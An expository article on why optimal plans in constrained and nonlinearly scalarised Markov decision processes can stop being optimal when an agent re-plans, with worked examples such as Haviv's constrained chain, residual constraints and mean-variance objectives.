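# Time inconsistency of optimal policies under constraints and nonlinear combinations of objectives

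## Decision processes, policies and goals with several measures

Time inconsistency occurs when an agent chooses the best plan available at the start, follows it, and later judges a different course to be better. Economists have long studied this in people whose tastes change. It also arises in agents whose goal stays fixed, if that goal puts a limit on an average or combines several averages nonlinearly.

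Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, give the example of a woman who holds a lottery ticket. She wants as enjoyable a life as possible while keeping her probability of going broke before retirement at or below 30 percent. Before the draw, she plans what to do if she loses and what to do if she wins. She will almost certainly lose, so that probability depends almost entirely on what she does after losing. Buying a yacht in that case would raise it to 40 percent, so she rules the yacht out. Winning is so unlikely that even certain ruin afterwards would barely change the total, so she plans to squander everything if she wins. Then she wins. She solves the problem again from her new position, with the same goal and the same 30 percent limit, and finds that squandering the money would break the limit. She drops that part of the plan, although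 the plan had already taken the possibility of a win into account.

When does a plan that was best at the start stop being best in a situation it leads to? What does an agent lose by re-planning at that point, and what does it lose by keeping the original plan? Does this change in which plan is best count against the goal?

### The model and its policies

The usual model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. At each step the agent observes the state, acts, collects a reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" refers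 to the assumption that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward today. Modellers usually leave out the discount in problems that end after a fixed number of steps. Because the process involves chance, the same plan can produce different returns, so the usual goal is to maximise the expected return, the average over all possible outcomes.

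A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it can use the whole history, meaning all past states and actions together with the present state. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, defines a policy as a map from histories to probability distributions over actions. A commuter who stands at the same junction every morning can illustrate narrower classes of policy. Always taking the motorway is a stationary deterministic policy, because the choice depends only on the current state and involves no chance. Tossing a coin each morning is also stationary, but randomised. Taking the motorway on odd dates is non-stationary, because the choice depends on the date. Avoiding the motorway the day after a bad jam is history-dependent.

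When the objective is a single summed reward, there is one deterministic stationary policy that does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state, so randomizing or using the history brings no improvement. Roijers and colleagues give this as a standard theorem.

### Bellman's principle

That theorem rests on the principle of optimality, which the mathematician Richard Bellman put at the centre of the field and named in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). Under this principle, whatever the first state and the first decisions, the rest of an optimal policy must itself be optimal for the state those decisions produced. An agent who follows such a policy can therefore re-plan at any moment and will find that it is still optimal.

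The reason takes a few lines. Suppose a plan starts in state $s$ with action $a$, and write $W(s')$ for the expected return that the rest of the plan earns from $s'$ onwards. The plan's value is

$$V = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, W(s').$$

Suppose that at one possible next state $y$ some other continuation would earn $\delta > 0$ more than the plan does. Switching to that continuation only at $y$ leaves every other term unchanged and raises the value at the start by $\gamma P(y\mid s,a)\,\delta > 0$, so the original plan was not the best one. The same conclusion follows for a state $t$ steps away, where the gain is $\gamma^t$ times the probability of being there times $\delta$. A best plan therefore has a best continuation at every state it reaches with positive probability.

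The condition about positive probability matters a little. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* contains a counterexample to a looser reading of the principle, in which a policy prescribes a foolish action at a state that the process reaches with probability zero. The mistake does not change the average result, so the policy is still optimal.

This derivation uses addition in two ways. The reward already collected is added as a constant, so it cannot change which continuation ranks highest. Each branch also contributes its own term, so an improvement at $y$ does not lower the value of the other branches. Chong and colleagues quote a remark by Eric Denardo, the author of a textbook on the subject, that the word "principle" misleads because the result follows from "more primitive things". For a summed reward, those things are this addition and the averaging. The lottery winner's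 goal does not separate the branches in this way, because how much risk she may run after a win depends on how much she would have run after a loss.

A shopkeeper is planning for two days, with no discounting. Today she can advertise, at a cost of 2, or do nothing. Tomorrow will be either busy or quiet, and the probability that it is busy is 0.8 if she advertises and 0.3 if she does not. On a busy day she earns 12 with a hired helper and 9 alone. On a quiet day she earns 3 by closing early and 1 by staying open.

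She can solve this by working backward. A busy day is worth 12 and a quiet one 3. Advertising is then worth $-2 + 0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 3 = 8.2$, and doing nothing is worth $0.3 \times 12 + 0.7 \times 3 = 5.7$, so she advertises. If she instead planned to advertise and then work alone on a busy day, the plan would be worth only 5.8. Switching to the helper adds 3 on the busy branch and $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ to the whole plan, which brings the total back to 8.2. When the busy day arrives and she thinks again, using the helper is still better, by 12 to 9, or by 10 to 7 if she subtracts the money she spent on advertising.

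Working backwards like this gives Bellman's equation, in which $V^*(s)$ stands for the best expected return available from $s$:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

### Averages as shares of time

With several rewards it helps to have a description of a policy that does not depend on any of them. The occupancy measure provides one. For each state and action it gives the discounted share of time that the policy spends on that pair:

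$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses it to rewrite the expected return. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward. Multiply by $\gamma^t$, add over all steps, and collect the terms that belong to each pair:

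$$(1-\gamma)\,V = \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The expected return is linear in the shares for any reward. If an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two policies, its shares are the average of the two policies' shares, and its expected return for any reward is the average of their expected returns.

Szepesvári also shows that stationary policies can produce every occupancy measure that any policy can. Given the shares $\nu$ of any policy, even a history-dependent one, the stationary policy that chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')$ has the same shares. In a one-state example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from earlier work, there are two rewards, and three actions give $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the third action returns $(10,10)$. Alternating between the first two, starting with the first,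 returns about $(15.8, 14.2)$, which is better on both rewards. Alternation is not stationary, but its shares of the two actions are about 0.526 and 0.474. A stationary policy that picks them with those probabilities at every step has the same expected returns.

Alternation yields $(15.8, 14.2)$ in every run, while the randomising agent gets more of the first reward in some runs and more of the second in others. The occupancy measure determines the average rewards but not how much individual runs vary around them. This omission doesn't matter for a goal that depends only on averages.

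### Limits on some of the returns

A constrained MDP has several rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_n$ and asks for a policy that maximises one expected return while the others stay within limits:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(r_0,\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(r_i,\mu) \ge \theta_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,n.$$

Here $V^\pi(r_i,\mu)$ is the expected return of reward $r_i$ under policy $\pi$ when the starting state is drawn from $\mu$. An upper limit on a cost fits the same form after a change of sign. So does a limit on a probability, since a probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The ticket holder's 30 percent is such a limit. All of these are expected constraints, which limit the average over all possible runs from the start, so a single run may go far beyond them.

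Unlike an additional objective, a constraint can't be traded off against the others. Roijers and colleagues point out that a policy that breaks any constraint ranks below every policy that meets all of them, however well it does on the main reward.

Since each expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, each limit is one linear inequality on the shares. The shares must also satisfy one linear equation per state, which balances the time spent there against the arrivals. The problem is therefore a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation with fast solution methods.

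Unlike an ordinary MDP, a constrained MDP may have no deterministic optimal policy, as a two-state example of Szepesvári's shows. In the left state the agent can stay, which gives 0 on both rewards, or move right, which gives $+1$ on the main reward and $-1$ on the limited one. In the right state it can only stay, which gives $+1$ on both. Only the first step counts ($\gamma = 0$), and the limited return must average at least 0. Suppose the process starts on the left with probability 0.75, and let $q$ be the probability of moving right from there. The main return is $0.75q + 0.25$ and the limited return is $-0.75q + 0.25$. The limit therefore allows $q$ up to $1/3$, which gives a main return of 0.5. A deterministic policy can only set $q$ to 0 or 1. Since $q = 1$ breaks the limit, it must use $q = 0$, which gives a main return of only 0.25.

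Randomising thus doubles the result, and little of it is needed. With $M$ constraints, according to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one would. The best $q$ also depends on where the process is likely to start, which matters more for re-planning. If it is certain to start in the left state, the limit permits no move, and if it starts there with probability one half or less, the agent can always move. No single policy is therefore best from every starting state, as one would be with a single summed reward.

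### One number from several returns

An agent can combine all its returns instead of limiting some of them. The return vector $\mathbf{G}$ lists the total of each reward over a run, and a scalarisation $u$ turns this vector into a single number to be maximised. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the agent can replace each step's rewards with their weighted sum. The problem is then an MDP with one reward, so Bellman's principle holds.

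If the scalarisation $u$ is nonlinear, it matters whether it is applied before or after averaging. Utility of expected returns, called SER in the literature, averages the returns first and then applies $u$, giving $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$. Expected utility of returns, or ESR, applies $u$ to the return of each run and then averages, giving $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two criteria disagree. The function $u$ is the sum of the logarithms of the returns from two rewards, which favours balance between them. The agent can take $(4,4)$ for certain or toss a fair coin between $(9,1)$ and $(1,9)$.

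| Option | Expected returns | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | (4, 4) | log 16 ≈ 2.77 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | log 25 ≈ 3.22 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |

Every run of the coin toss is lopsided, but the average over runs is balanced and larger than the guaranteed $(4,4)$. An agent therefore prefers the toss if it averages over runs before scoring, but prefers $(4,4)$ if it scores each run first.

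Whether to average the outcomes before or after combining the measures depends on whether the person concerned is affected by the average or by each outcome separately. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company whose servers process many videos every day, so that it in effect receives the average, with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The right order can differ even when the measures are the same. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning (2021)* describes a commuter whose employer is flexible, so that early days make up for late ones, and the same commuter with an employer who fines every late arrival. Average journey time is a reasonable criterion in the flexible job, but with the fines each journey has to be judged separately.

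Mertens and colleagues add a case in which the nonlinearity applies to each step separately. The risk of injury in a car rises steeply with the force of an impact, but many light bumps do not add up to one heavy crash. An agent can therefore apply $u$ to each step's rewards before summing. The result is an ordinary summed reward, however curved $u$ is, so re-planning later produces the same plan.

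## Time consistency, stationarity and dependence on history

An agent that re-plans solves at least two problems, one at the start and one later, and whether the plans agree depends on how the two problems are related. The usual advice is that an agent should not later change a policy it designed at the first stage. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call this "a rather vague principle" because it does not specify what the agent optimises at the later stages. The advice is empty if the later goal can be anything, since an agent that becomes indifferent to everything after its first move will always find its old plan optimal, along with every other plan.

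### An exact definition

*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) treats consistency as a property of a family of problems, one starting at each moment. The family is time-consistent if the strategies that solve the original problem remain optimal for all later problems.

When an agent's goal stays fixed, the natural family of problems repeats the same problem in each new situation. The rewards, limits, scalarisation and any end date stay the same, but the agent now averages only over what can still happen. Let $h$ be a situation, meaning everything that has happened up to some moment, and let $\mathcal{P}(h)$ be the problem the agent faces there. The original problem is time-consistent if, for every plan that is optimal at the start and every $h$ that this plan reaches with positive probability, the rest of the plan is optimal for $\mathcal{P}(h)$. A plan can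 fail this test because another continuation earns more, or because the rest of the plan breaks a limit that now applies only to the remaining possibilities.

Karnam, Ma and Zhang (2016), in *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems*, write the condition as an equation. If $u^*$ is the plan made at time 0 and $u^{t,*}$ the plan made at time $t$, then $u^{t,*}_s = u^*_s$ for every later time $s$. This equation is too strict when several plans tie for best. It is also meaningless if no optimal plan exists, a difficulty that Karnam and colleagues raise.

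### Rival definitions

*Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* describes two approaches to time consistency. Some researchers put conditions on the measure an agent uses to rank uncertain outcomes, while others look directly at whether solutions stay optimal as information arrives.

Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, defines time consistency as a property of optimal policies. He uses a tree in which each node is a state of the world at some date and its children are the states that may follow. His principle is that an optimal decision at a node should not depend on scenarios that the agent already knows cannot happen. He formalizes this by assigning an objective to every node and requiring that a policy that is optimal at one node remain optimal at the nodes after it. This holds if the agent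 can compute the best value at each node from the immediate cost and the best values at the next nodes, as in Bellman's equation.

An equation that merely resembles Bellman's is not enough, as Shapiro shows with an investor who wants to minimise the average loss over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes. This measure, the conditional value-at-risk, can take the form

$$\min_r \Big\{ r + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - r, 0)\big] \Big\},$$

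where $Z$ is the loss and the best $r$ is roughly the loss at which the worst share begins. Once the investor has chosen $r$, the rest is an ordinary expected value, and working backwards solves it. But the best $r$ depends on every scenario that was possible at the start. An investor who has moved down one branch and still uses the old $r$ is making decisions that depend on branches now out of reach, so Shapiro classes this formulation as inconsistent.

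*Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems* (Osogami and Morimura, 2021; first presented in 2012) calls a problem time-consistent if its optimal policy does not depend on when the agent solves it. Osogami and Morimura also regard time consistency as a minimal requirement of rationality, but this does not follow from the definition. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) calls such a problem "consistent" and distinguishes two properties of the objective. Let $Y$ and $Z$ be two uncertain results that an agent ranks today and will rank again tomorrow, when it knows more.

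- The objective is *time-consistent* if an agent that is sure to rank $Z$ at least as high as $Y$ tomorrow also ranks $Z$ at least as high today.
- The objective is *optimality-consistent* if an agent that is sure to rank $Z$ at least as high tomorrow, and has some chance of ranking it strictly higher, ranks $Z$ strictly higher today.

Neither property implies the other. In one of their examples, chance leads with equal probability to a state where the cost is 4 or to a state where the agent can choose a cost of 2 or 1. An agent that minimises the worst possible cost is indifferent at the start between choosing 2 and choosing 1, since the worst case is 4 either way. A plan to choose 2 is therefore optimal at the start, but not once the agent reaches the choice. This objective is time-consistent because a change that makes no branch worse cannot make the worst case worse, but it is not optimality-consistent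 because improving one branch may leave the worst case unchanged.

In the opposite case, a ranking is optimality-consistent but not time-consistent. For example, a guest prefers today to have fish tomorrow, but once at the table she will be indifferent between fish and meat. Her plan to have fish is still optimal then, but so is meat, and if she decides afresh she may choose meat, which she ranked lower when she planned.

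Optimality-consistency therefore ensures that the old plan is still among the best, while time-consistency of the objective ensures that re-planning does no harm by the earlier agent's standard. Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, base their definition on the second idea. They require the policy that results from re-planning at every step to be worth as much, at each time, as the plan the agent preferred at that time. They prove that this holds for every set of available policies exactly when the agent's ranking has the first of the two properties above, applied to policies that agree up to the later date. By the standard held at the start, the agent who pays 1 instead of 2 loses nothing, but the guest may.

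The phrase "every set of available policies" matters because a test of the goal itself has to leave the later agent free to choose. If an investor can only buy at the start and hold, re-planning never changes anything, and Cohen and Elliott count the investor's decision as time-consistent whatever the goal.

An expected sum has both properties, because a strict improvement in a branch with positive probability raises the average and a tie in every branch leaves it unchanged. Shapiro's *Interchangeability principle and dynamic equations in risk averse stochastic programming* discusses the role of this strictness for risk measures in general. With the constraints and nonlinear objectives below, the difference between the definitions hardly matters, because the old plan stops being optimal and the re-planning agent also does worse by the original objective.

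### Stationary plans that do not last

A stationary policy does not depend on the date. A policy is time-consistent if an agent that solves its problem again later would still choose to follow it, so a policy that depends on the date can be time-consistent. Suppose a firm's lease on a workshop ends after three days. Each evening the firm can service its machine at a cost of 1, which raises the next day's earnings by 2. The best plan is to service the machine on the first two evenings and not on the last. The action changes with the date, but a firm that re-plans on any evening still chooses the remaining actions in the original plan.

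This agreement depends on the end date staying fixed. If the firm always plans for the next three days, it will service the machine on the third evening, contrary to its first plan. Such moving horizons also occur in regulation. Under the Basel II banking accords, regulators calculate market risk over a ten-day period. Cohen and Elliott show that investment decisions with a moving horizon are not time-consistent in general.

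The opposite mistake, assuming that a stationary policy must be time consistent, is more common with constrained MDPs. If all the rewards share one discount factor and some policy meets the limits, a constrained MDP has an optimal stationary policy. An agent following this policy may still have reason to revise it, even though the policy already specifies what to do in every state. The proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows why.

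Take any policy, however much it uses the past, with occupancy measure $\nu(s,a)$, and let $\nu(s)$ be its total share of time in state $s$. The agent is in a state $s'$ either because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere else, so

$$\nu(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Let $\pi'$ be the stationary policy from the previous section, with $\pi'(a\mid s) = \nu(s,a)/\nu(s)$. In states the original policy never visits, any choice will do. Substituting $\nu(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)$ for $\nu(s,a)$ gives

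$$\nu(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s} \nu(s) \sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\, P(s'\mid s,a).$$

These are the equations that the shares of $\pi'$ must satisfy. Because $\gamma < 1$, they have only one solution, so $\pi'$ spends the same share of time in every state and on every action as the original policy. Every expected return is therefore the same under both policies. If the original policy was optimal and met the limits, $\pi'$ is also optimal and meets them. The argument works only with a common discount factor, because each discount factor produces its own set of shares.

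The starting distribution $\mu$ appears in both equations. The proof finds a stationary policy that matches the best policy for that $\mu$, and a different $\mu$ may lead to a different policy. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, address the need to solve the constrained MDP again whenever the starting distribution changes. They bound how much the best value can change, so that a user can judge whether the old policy is still good enough without solving the new problem.

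An agent that re-plans uses a different starting distribution each time. At first it averages over everything that may happen, and later it puts probability one on its current state.

### The two-state example

The two-state example from the previous section, with left state L and right state R, shows the effect in a single step. Moving out of L earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the limited one, while staying in R earns 1 on both. The average of the limited reward must be at least 0. The agent starts in L with probability 0.8 and plans before it learns where it starts.

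If the agent stays in L with probability $p$, its limited return averages $0.8(p-1) + 0.2$. This is at least 0 when $p \ge 0.75$. Since staying reduces the main reward, the best plan is to stay with probability 0.75, which earns $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.4$.

The agent then sees that it is in L and solves the same problem again. The limited return is now $p - 1$, so the limit permits only $p = 1$ and the agent stays for certain. If it always re-plans this way, it earns 0 in L and 1 in R. This averages 0.2 from the start, half of what the plan would have earned.

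| Situation | Probability | Limited return under the plan | Limited return after re-planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0 |
| R | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.2 |

The plan uses the surplus in R to allow some moves in L. Once the agent knows it is in L, the re-planned problem no longer contains R, so there is no surplus to use. The re-planning agent respects the limit in each state separately and leaves 0.2 of its allowance unused on average. The plan remains optimal in L under a residual constraint, which here requires a limited return of at least $-0.25$ instead of 0.

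Chong and colleagues apply Shapiro's principle to constrained MDPs and similarly conclude that arriving at a state is different from starting there, because what would have happened in a branch the agent did not take still affects what it may do. Osogami and Morimura compare two agents that are in the same state and have the same goal. One planned from an earlier moment and the other begins there, yet their best policies can differ. In L, the agent that planned beforehand moves with probability 0.25 and the other never moves.

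### One best policy for every start

With a single summed reward, one policy is best from every start. The two-state example shows that this uniform optimality is different from time consistency, but whether the example has it depends on what counts as a start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* distinguishes starting states from starting distributions. Always staying in L is best if the agent is certain to start in L, and also if it starts in R, where it has no choice to make, so the same policy is best from both starting states. No policy is best for every starting distribution, because the optimal probability of staying depends on how likely the agent is to start in L.

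Having a best policy for each starting state does not make the problem time-consistent, because an agent that faces a mixture of starting states can do better than by using those policies. Tercan and Ozay point out that conditioning a policy on the starting state gives one that works for all starting distributions. Such a policy is no longer Markovian, since it depends on where the run began. It also treats each starting state as a separate problem, as the re-planning agent does. This can give a lower value, because by Tercan and Ozay's inequality the best value for a mixture of starts is at least the average of the best values for the separate starts. In the two-state example, the best value for the mixture is 0.4 and the average is 0.2.

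Time consistency also does not require uniform optimality. If the agent is certain to start in L, it plans to stay there, and re-planning in L gives the same plan. No policy for this process is best for every starting distribution, but the problem is then still time-consistent, because consistency depends only on the situations that the plan can reach.

### The need to randomise

Constrained problems often require randomization, which is also distinct from time inconsistency. Suppose a risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5. An agent that acts once should choose the risky action with probability 0.5. If it randomizes and acts in a single step, it has no later chance to change its mind, so the problem is trivially time-consistent.

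The result changes if the agent can reconsider after the coin toss. Suppose the coin lands heads, which means taking the risky action. The zero-cost tails outcome can no longer offset the risky action's cost, because it did not happen. The action would now incur a cost of 1 for certain, which exceeds the limit, so the agent tosses again. Whether a randomised plan is time-consistent can therefore depend on whether the model includes a decision point between the toss and the action.

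### Plans that use the past

A plan can also depend on history and remain optimal when the agent re-plans. Suppose a traveller needs 3 coins for a ticket home and wants the best chance of having them. A first toss gives her 0 or 2 coins with equal probability. She can then take 1 coin for certain or gamble on an even chance of 3 coins or none. She should take the certain coin if she has 2 coins and gamble if she has none. Her choice depends on the past, but she would make the same choice if she re-planned after the first toss, taking into account the coins she has. Osogami and Morimura likewise treat a target for total earnings as a case where the action should depend on what the agent has already earned. Here the past affects the choice through the accrued return, which the agent can include in its state.

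*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which the best plan depends on the past and the agent may abandon it if it re-plans after the first reward. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It wants a high average total with low variance. The paper gives no numbers, so suppose the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the agent maximises the mean of the total minus 3 times its variance. There are four deterministic plans.

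| Choice after a first reward of 0 | Choice after a first reward of 1 | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The best plan is to take the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. Randomising does not improve on it. This plan beats always taking 1 only if the weight on the variance is more than 2.

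Suppose the first reward is 1, and the agent solves its problem again. Nothing is uncertain any more, so the variance is 0 whatever it does. Taking 1 gives a total of 2, while taking 0, as planned, gives a total of 1, so it takes 1. After a first reward of 0 it also takes 1, as planned. An agent that re-plans therefore always takes 1, and this policy is worth 0.75 when evaluated from the start, while the original plan is worth 1.

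The agent still knows that the first reward was 1 and can include it in the total. But giving up the second reward made sense only because it kept the total equal to the 1 that the agent would have received if the first reward had been 0. An agent that could not see the first reward would also do best by always taking 1, for the same 0.75, so observing the first reward helps only an agent that keeps to the original plan.

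Bowling and colleagues note that when no policy without memory is optimal, enlarging the state can make one optimal. If the state records the first reward, the policy of taking the opposite depends only on the current state. But this does not make the problem time-consistent, because the agent that re-plans already had this information.

Karnam and colleagues work out a continuous version, in which an investor chooses at every moment how much risk to take. With exposure $u$, wealth grows on average at rate $u$ and fluctuates in proportion to $u$. The investor maximises the mean of final wealth minus $1/(2c)$ times its variance. Starting from wealth $x_0$ with an end date $T$, the best exposure at wealth $x$ is

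$$u = x_0 + c\,e^{T} - x.$$

This is the gap between current wealth and a fixed target. If the investor solves the problem again at time $t$ with wealth $X_t$, the target becomes $X_t + c\,e^{T-t}$. Under the original plan, an investor who has been lucky takes less risk because she is closer to the target. If she re-plans at $t$, she starts with an exposure of $c\,e^{T-t}$ regardless of her past returns.

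### What an agent has to remember

To follow the original investment plan, the investor needs to know only her current wealth and the target. She does not have to remember every path her wealth might have taken, because the target already reflects them. The probability 0.75 likewise reflects the possible paths in the two-state example. An agent that keeps its policy can therefore carry it out with little or no memory. If it keeps only its goal, it has to work out the policy again, which may require information beyond its present situation.

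The table sorts goals by what an agent must know to reach its original plan again when it re-plans. For some goals, the current state is enough. Others also require the agent's actual past, which it can observe and store. For a limit on an average or for a variance, the agent must also know about branches that did not happen, including how likely they were and what it would have done in them. Re-planning leaves out the information about these branches, even when the agent remembers its own past perfectly.

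| Goal | What the agent must remember | Does re-planning confirm the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of one reward, or of a weighted sum of several | Nothing beyond the current state, and the date if there is a deadline | Yes |
| Expected utility of returns, including the probability of reaching a target | Its actual past: the accrued return | Yes, if it counts the accrued return |
| Expected reward under a sample-path constraint, such as a budget that no run may exceed | Its actual past: how much of the budget it has used | Yes, if only the remainder is still available |
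| Expected reward under an expected constraint | Branches that did not happen: how far each would have stayed within the limit or gone beyond it | Not in general |
| Mean return minus a multiple of its variance | Branches that did not happen: the returns they would have brought | Not in general |
| Utility of expected returns with a nonlinear scalarisation | Branches that did not happen: their expected return vectors | Not in general |

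## Limits on an average: why a constrained plan stops being optimal

In the two-state example, an agent that re-planned became too cautious and left part of its allowance unused. Re-planning can also lead an agent to break the limit it started with, even in a problem with a single decision and no need to randomise. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gave such an example, and most later discussion goes back to it.

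### Haviv's example

A process starts in state x. With probability 0.5 it moves to a group of states called chain 1 and stays there forever. Otherwise it moves to state y, where the agent makes its only decision. Action a leads to chain 2 and action b to chain 3, and the process never leaves the chain it enters. Each chain contains some bad states. The agent wants to maximize the long-run average reward per step while keeping the expected share of time in bad states to at most 0.125.

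| Destination | How the process gets there | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | By chance, from x | 0 | 0.2 |
| Chain 2 | Action a at y | 10 | 0.05 |
| Chain 3 | Action b at y | 20 | 0.1 |

At x, a plan to choose a has an expected bad share of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125$, which is exactly the limit. A plan to choose b has an expected bad share of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which is above the limit. Any chance of choosing b raises the share above 0.125, so choosing a is the only plan that meets the limit. It earns 5 per step on average.

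Now suppose the process reaches y and the agent solves the same problem from there. The bad share is 0.05 under a and 0.1 under b. Both are below the limit of 0.125, and b yields twice as much, so the agent switches to b. An agent that always re-plans at y will choose b every time it gets there. The expected bad share of that policy from x is 0.15, which exceeds the limit the agent accepted at x, even though choosing b satisfies the limit in the problem it solves at y.

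The example depends on chains that the process cannot leave. If each policy led to the same recurring group of states from every start, a stationary policy would have the same long-run averages from x and from y, so the plan would still be optimal when the problem is solved again at y. This argument fails with discounting, because the early steps count and depend on the start.

### The residual constraint

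Some limit at y must make the original plan optimal there, and averaging over the branches gives it. Let $w$ be the limit at the start, $p$ the probability of reaching y, and $g$ the average bad share in the other branches. If the bad share after y is $f$, the whole plan meets the limit when $pf + (1-p)g \le w$. Solving for $f$ gives

$$f \le w + \frac{1-p}{p}\,(w - g).$$

In Haviv's example this is $0.125 + 1 \times (0.125 - 0.2) = 0.05$. Chong and colleagues get the same number and use the term "residual slackness" for what remains of the limit at y. Only action a meets this residual constraint.

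The original plan must be optimal under the residual constraint, by an exchange argument. Suppose another continuation from y met that constraint and earned more. The agent could have included it in the plan from the start, earning more overall while still meeting the limit, so the original plan would not have been optimal. This is the argument behind Bellman's principle, restricted to continuations that leave enough of the allowance for the other branches.

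In the formula, $w - g$ is the part of the limit that the other branches leave unused, and $(1-p)/p$ is the odds against reaching y. If the other branches exceed the limit, as chain 1 does, the agent has to stay far enough below it at y to compensate. If they stay below the limit, the agent may exceed it at y, and the less likely y is, the larger the allowed excess.

The formula applies to long-run averages, which the few steps before y do not affect. For a limit on a total cost, the agent must also subtract the expected cost of those steps. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) covers limits on the final state of a system, using dam management as an example. The manager can follow an optimal rule that uses only the current state, but which rule is optimal depends on the initial state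 and the original limit. A manager who knows the current water level and the original limit, but not the initial state, cannot work the rule out again.

### A price on the limit

An agent can also keep to its plan by charging itself for the limited quantity. Chong and colleagues build their theorems on such a charge. Let $r$ be the reward at each step and $c$ the margin at that step, which in Haviv's example is $0.125 - 1$ in a bad state and $0.125$ in any other. Let $V^\pi(x)$ and $W^\pi(x)$ be the expected long-run averages of $r$ and $c$ under policy $\pi$, so that the limit becomes $W^\pi(x) \ge 0$. Their first theorem gives five conditions that together make a plan $\pi^*$ optimal from x:

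1. The plan meets the limit: $W^{\pi^*}(x) \ge 0$.
2. The price $\mu$ of the constraint is not negative.
3. The price is zero unless the plan uses up the limit exactly: $\mu W^{\pi^*}(x) = 0$.
4. A constant $V^*$ and a bounded function $L$ satisfy a Bellman equation for the reward plus the price times the margin:
$$V^* + L(s) = \max_a \big\{ r(s,a) + \mu\, c(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[L(s')] \big\}.$$
5. The plan always chooses an action that attains this maximum.

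Here $s'$ is the next state, $V^*$ is the average gain per step, and $L(s)$ measures the advantage of starting in state $s$. To prove the theorem, we consider any other policy $\pi$ that meets the limit. By condition 4, its $r + \mu c$ at each step is at most $V^* + L(s) - \mathbb{E}[L(s')]$. When we average over a long run, the $L$ terms cancel except for the first and the last, which become negligible, so $V^\pi(x) + \mu W^\pi(x) \le V^*$. Since $\mu$ and $W^\pi(x)$ are not negative, $V^\pi(x) \le V^*$. For the plan $\pi^*$, the first inequality is an equality and $\mu W^{\pi^*}(x)$ is zero, so $V^{\pi^*}(x) = V^*$.

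Chong and colleagues require condition 4 only at states the plan reaches. The proof also needs it at states that rival plans reach, because otherwise a rival plan could collect a high reward in a chain the original plan never enters.

The second theorem shows that the Bellman equation still holds, with the same $\mu$ and $L$, at every state the plan reaches with positive probability, and that the plan still chooses maximising actions there. Conditions 2, 4 and 5 therefore still hold after the move from x to y, but conditions 1 and 3 may not. Chong and colleagues regard condition 1 as the main obstacle and cite Haviv's example. In that example, however, the plan meets the original limit at y, with a bad share of 0.05 against a maximum of 0.125. Condition 3 fails instead, because the bad share is now below the limit while the multiplier $\mu$ is still positive.

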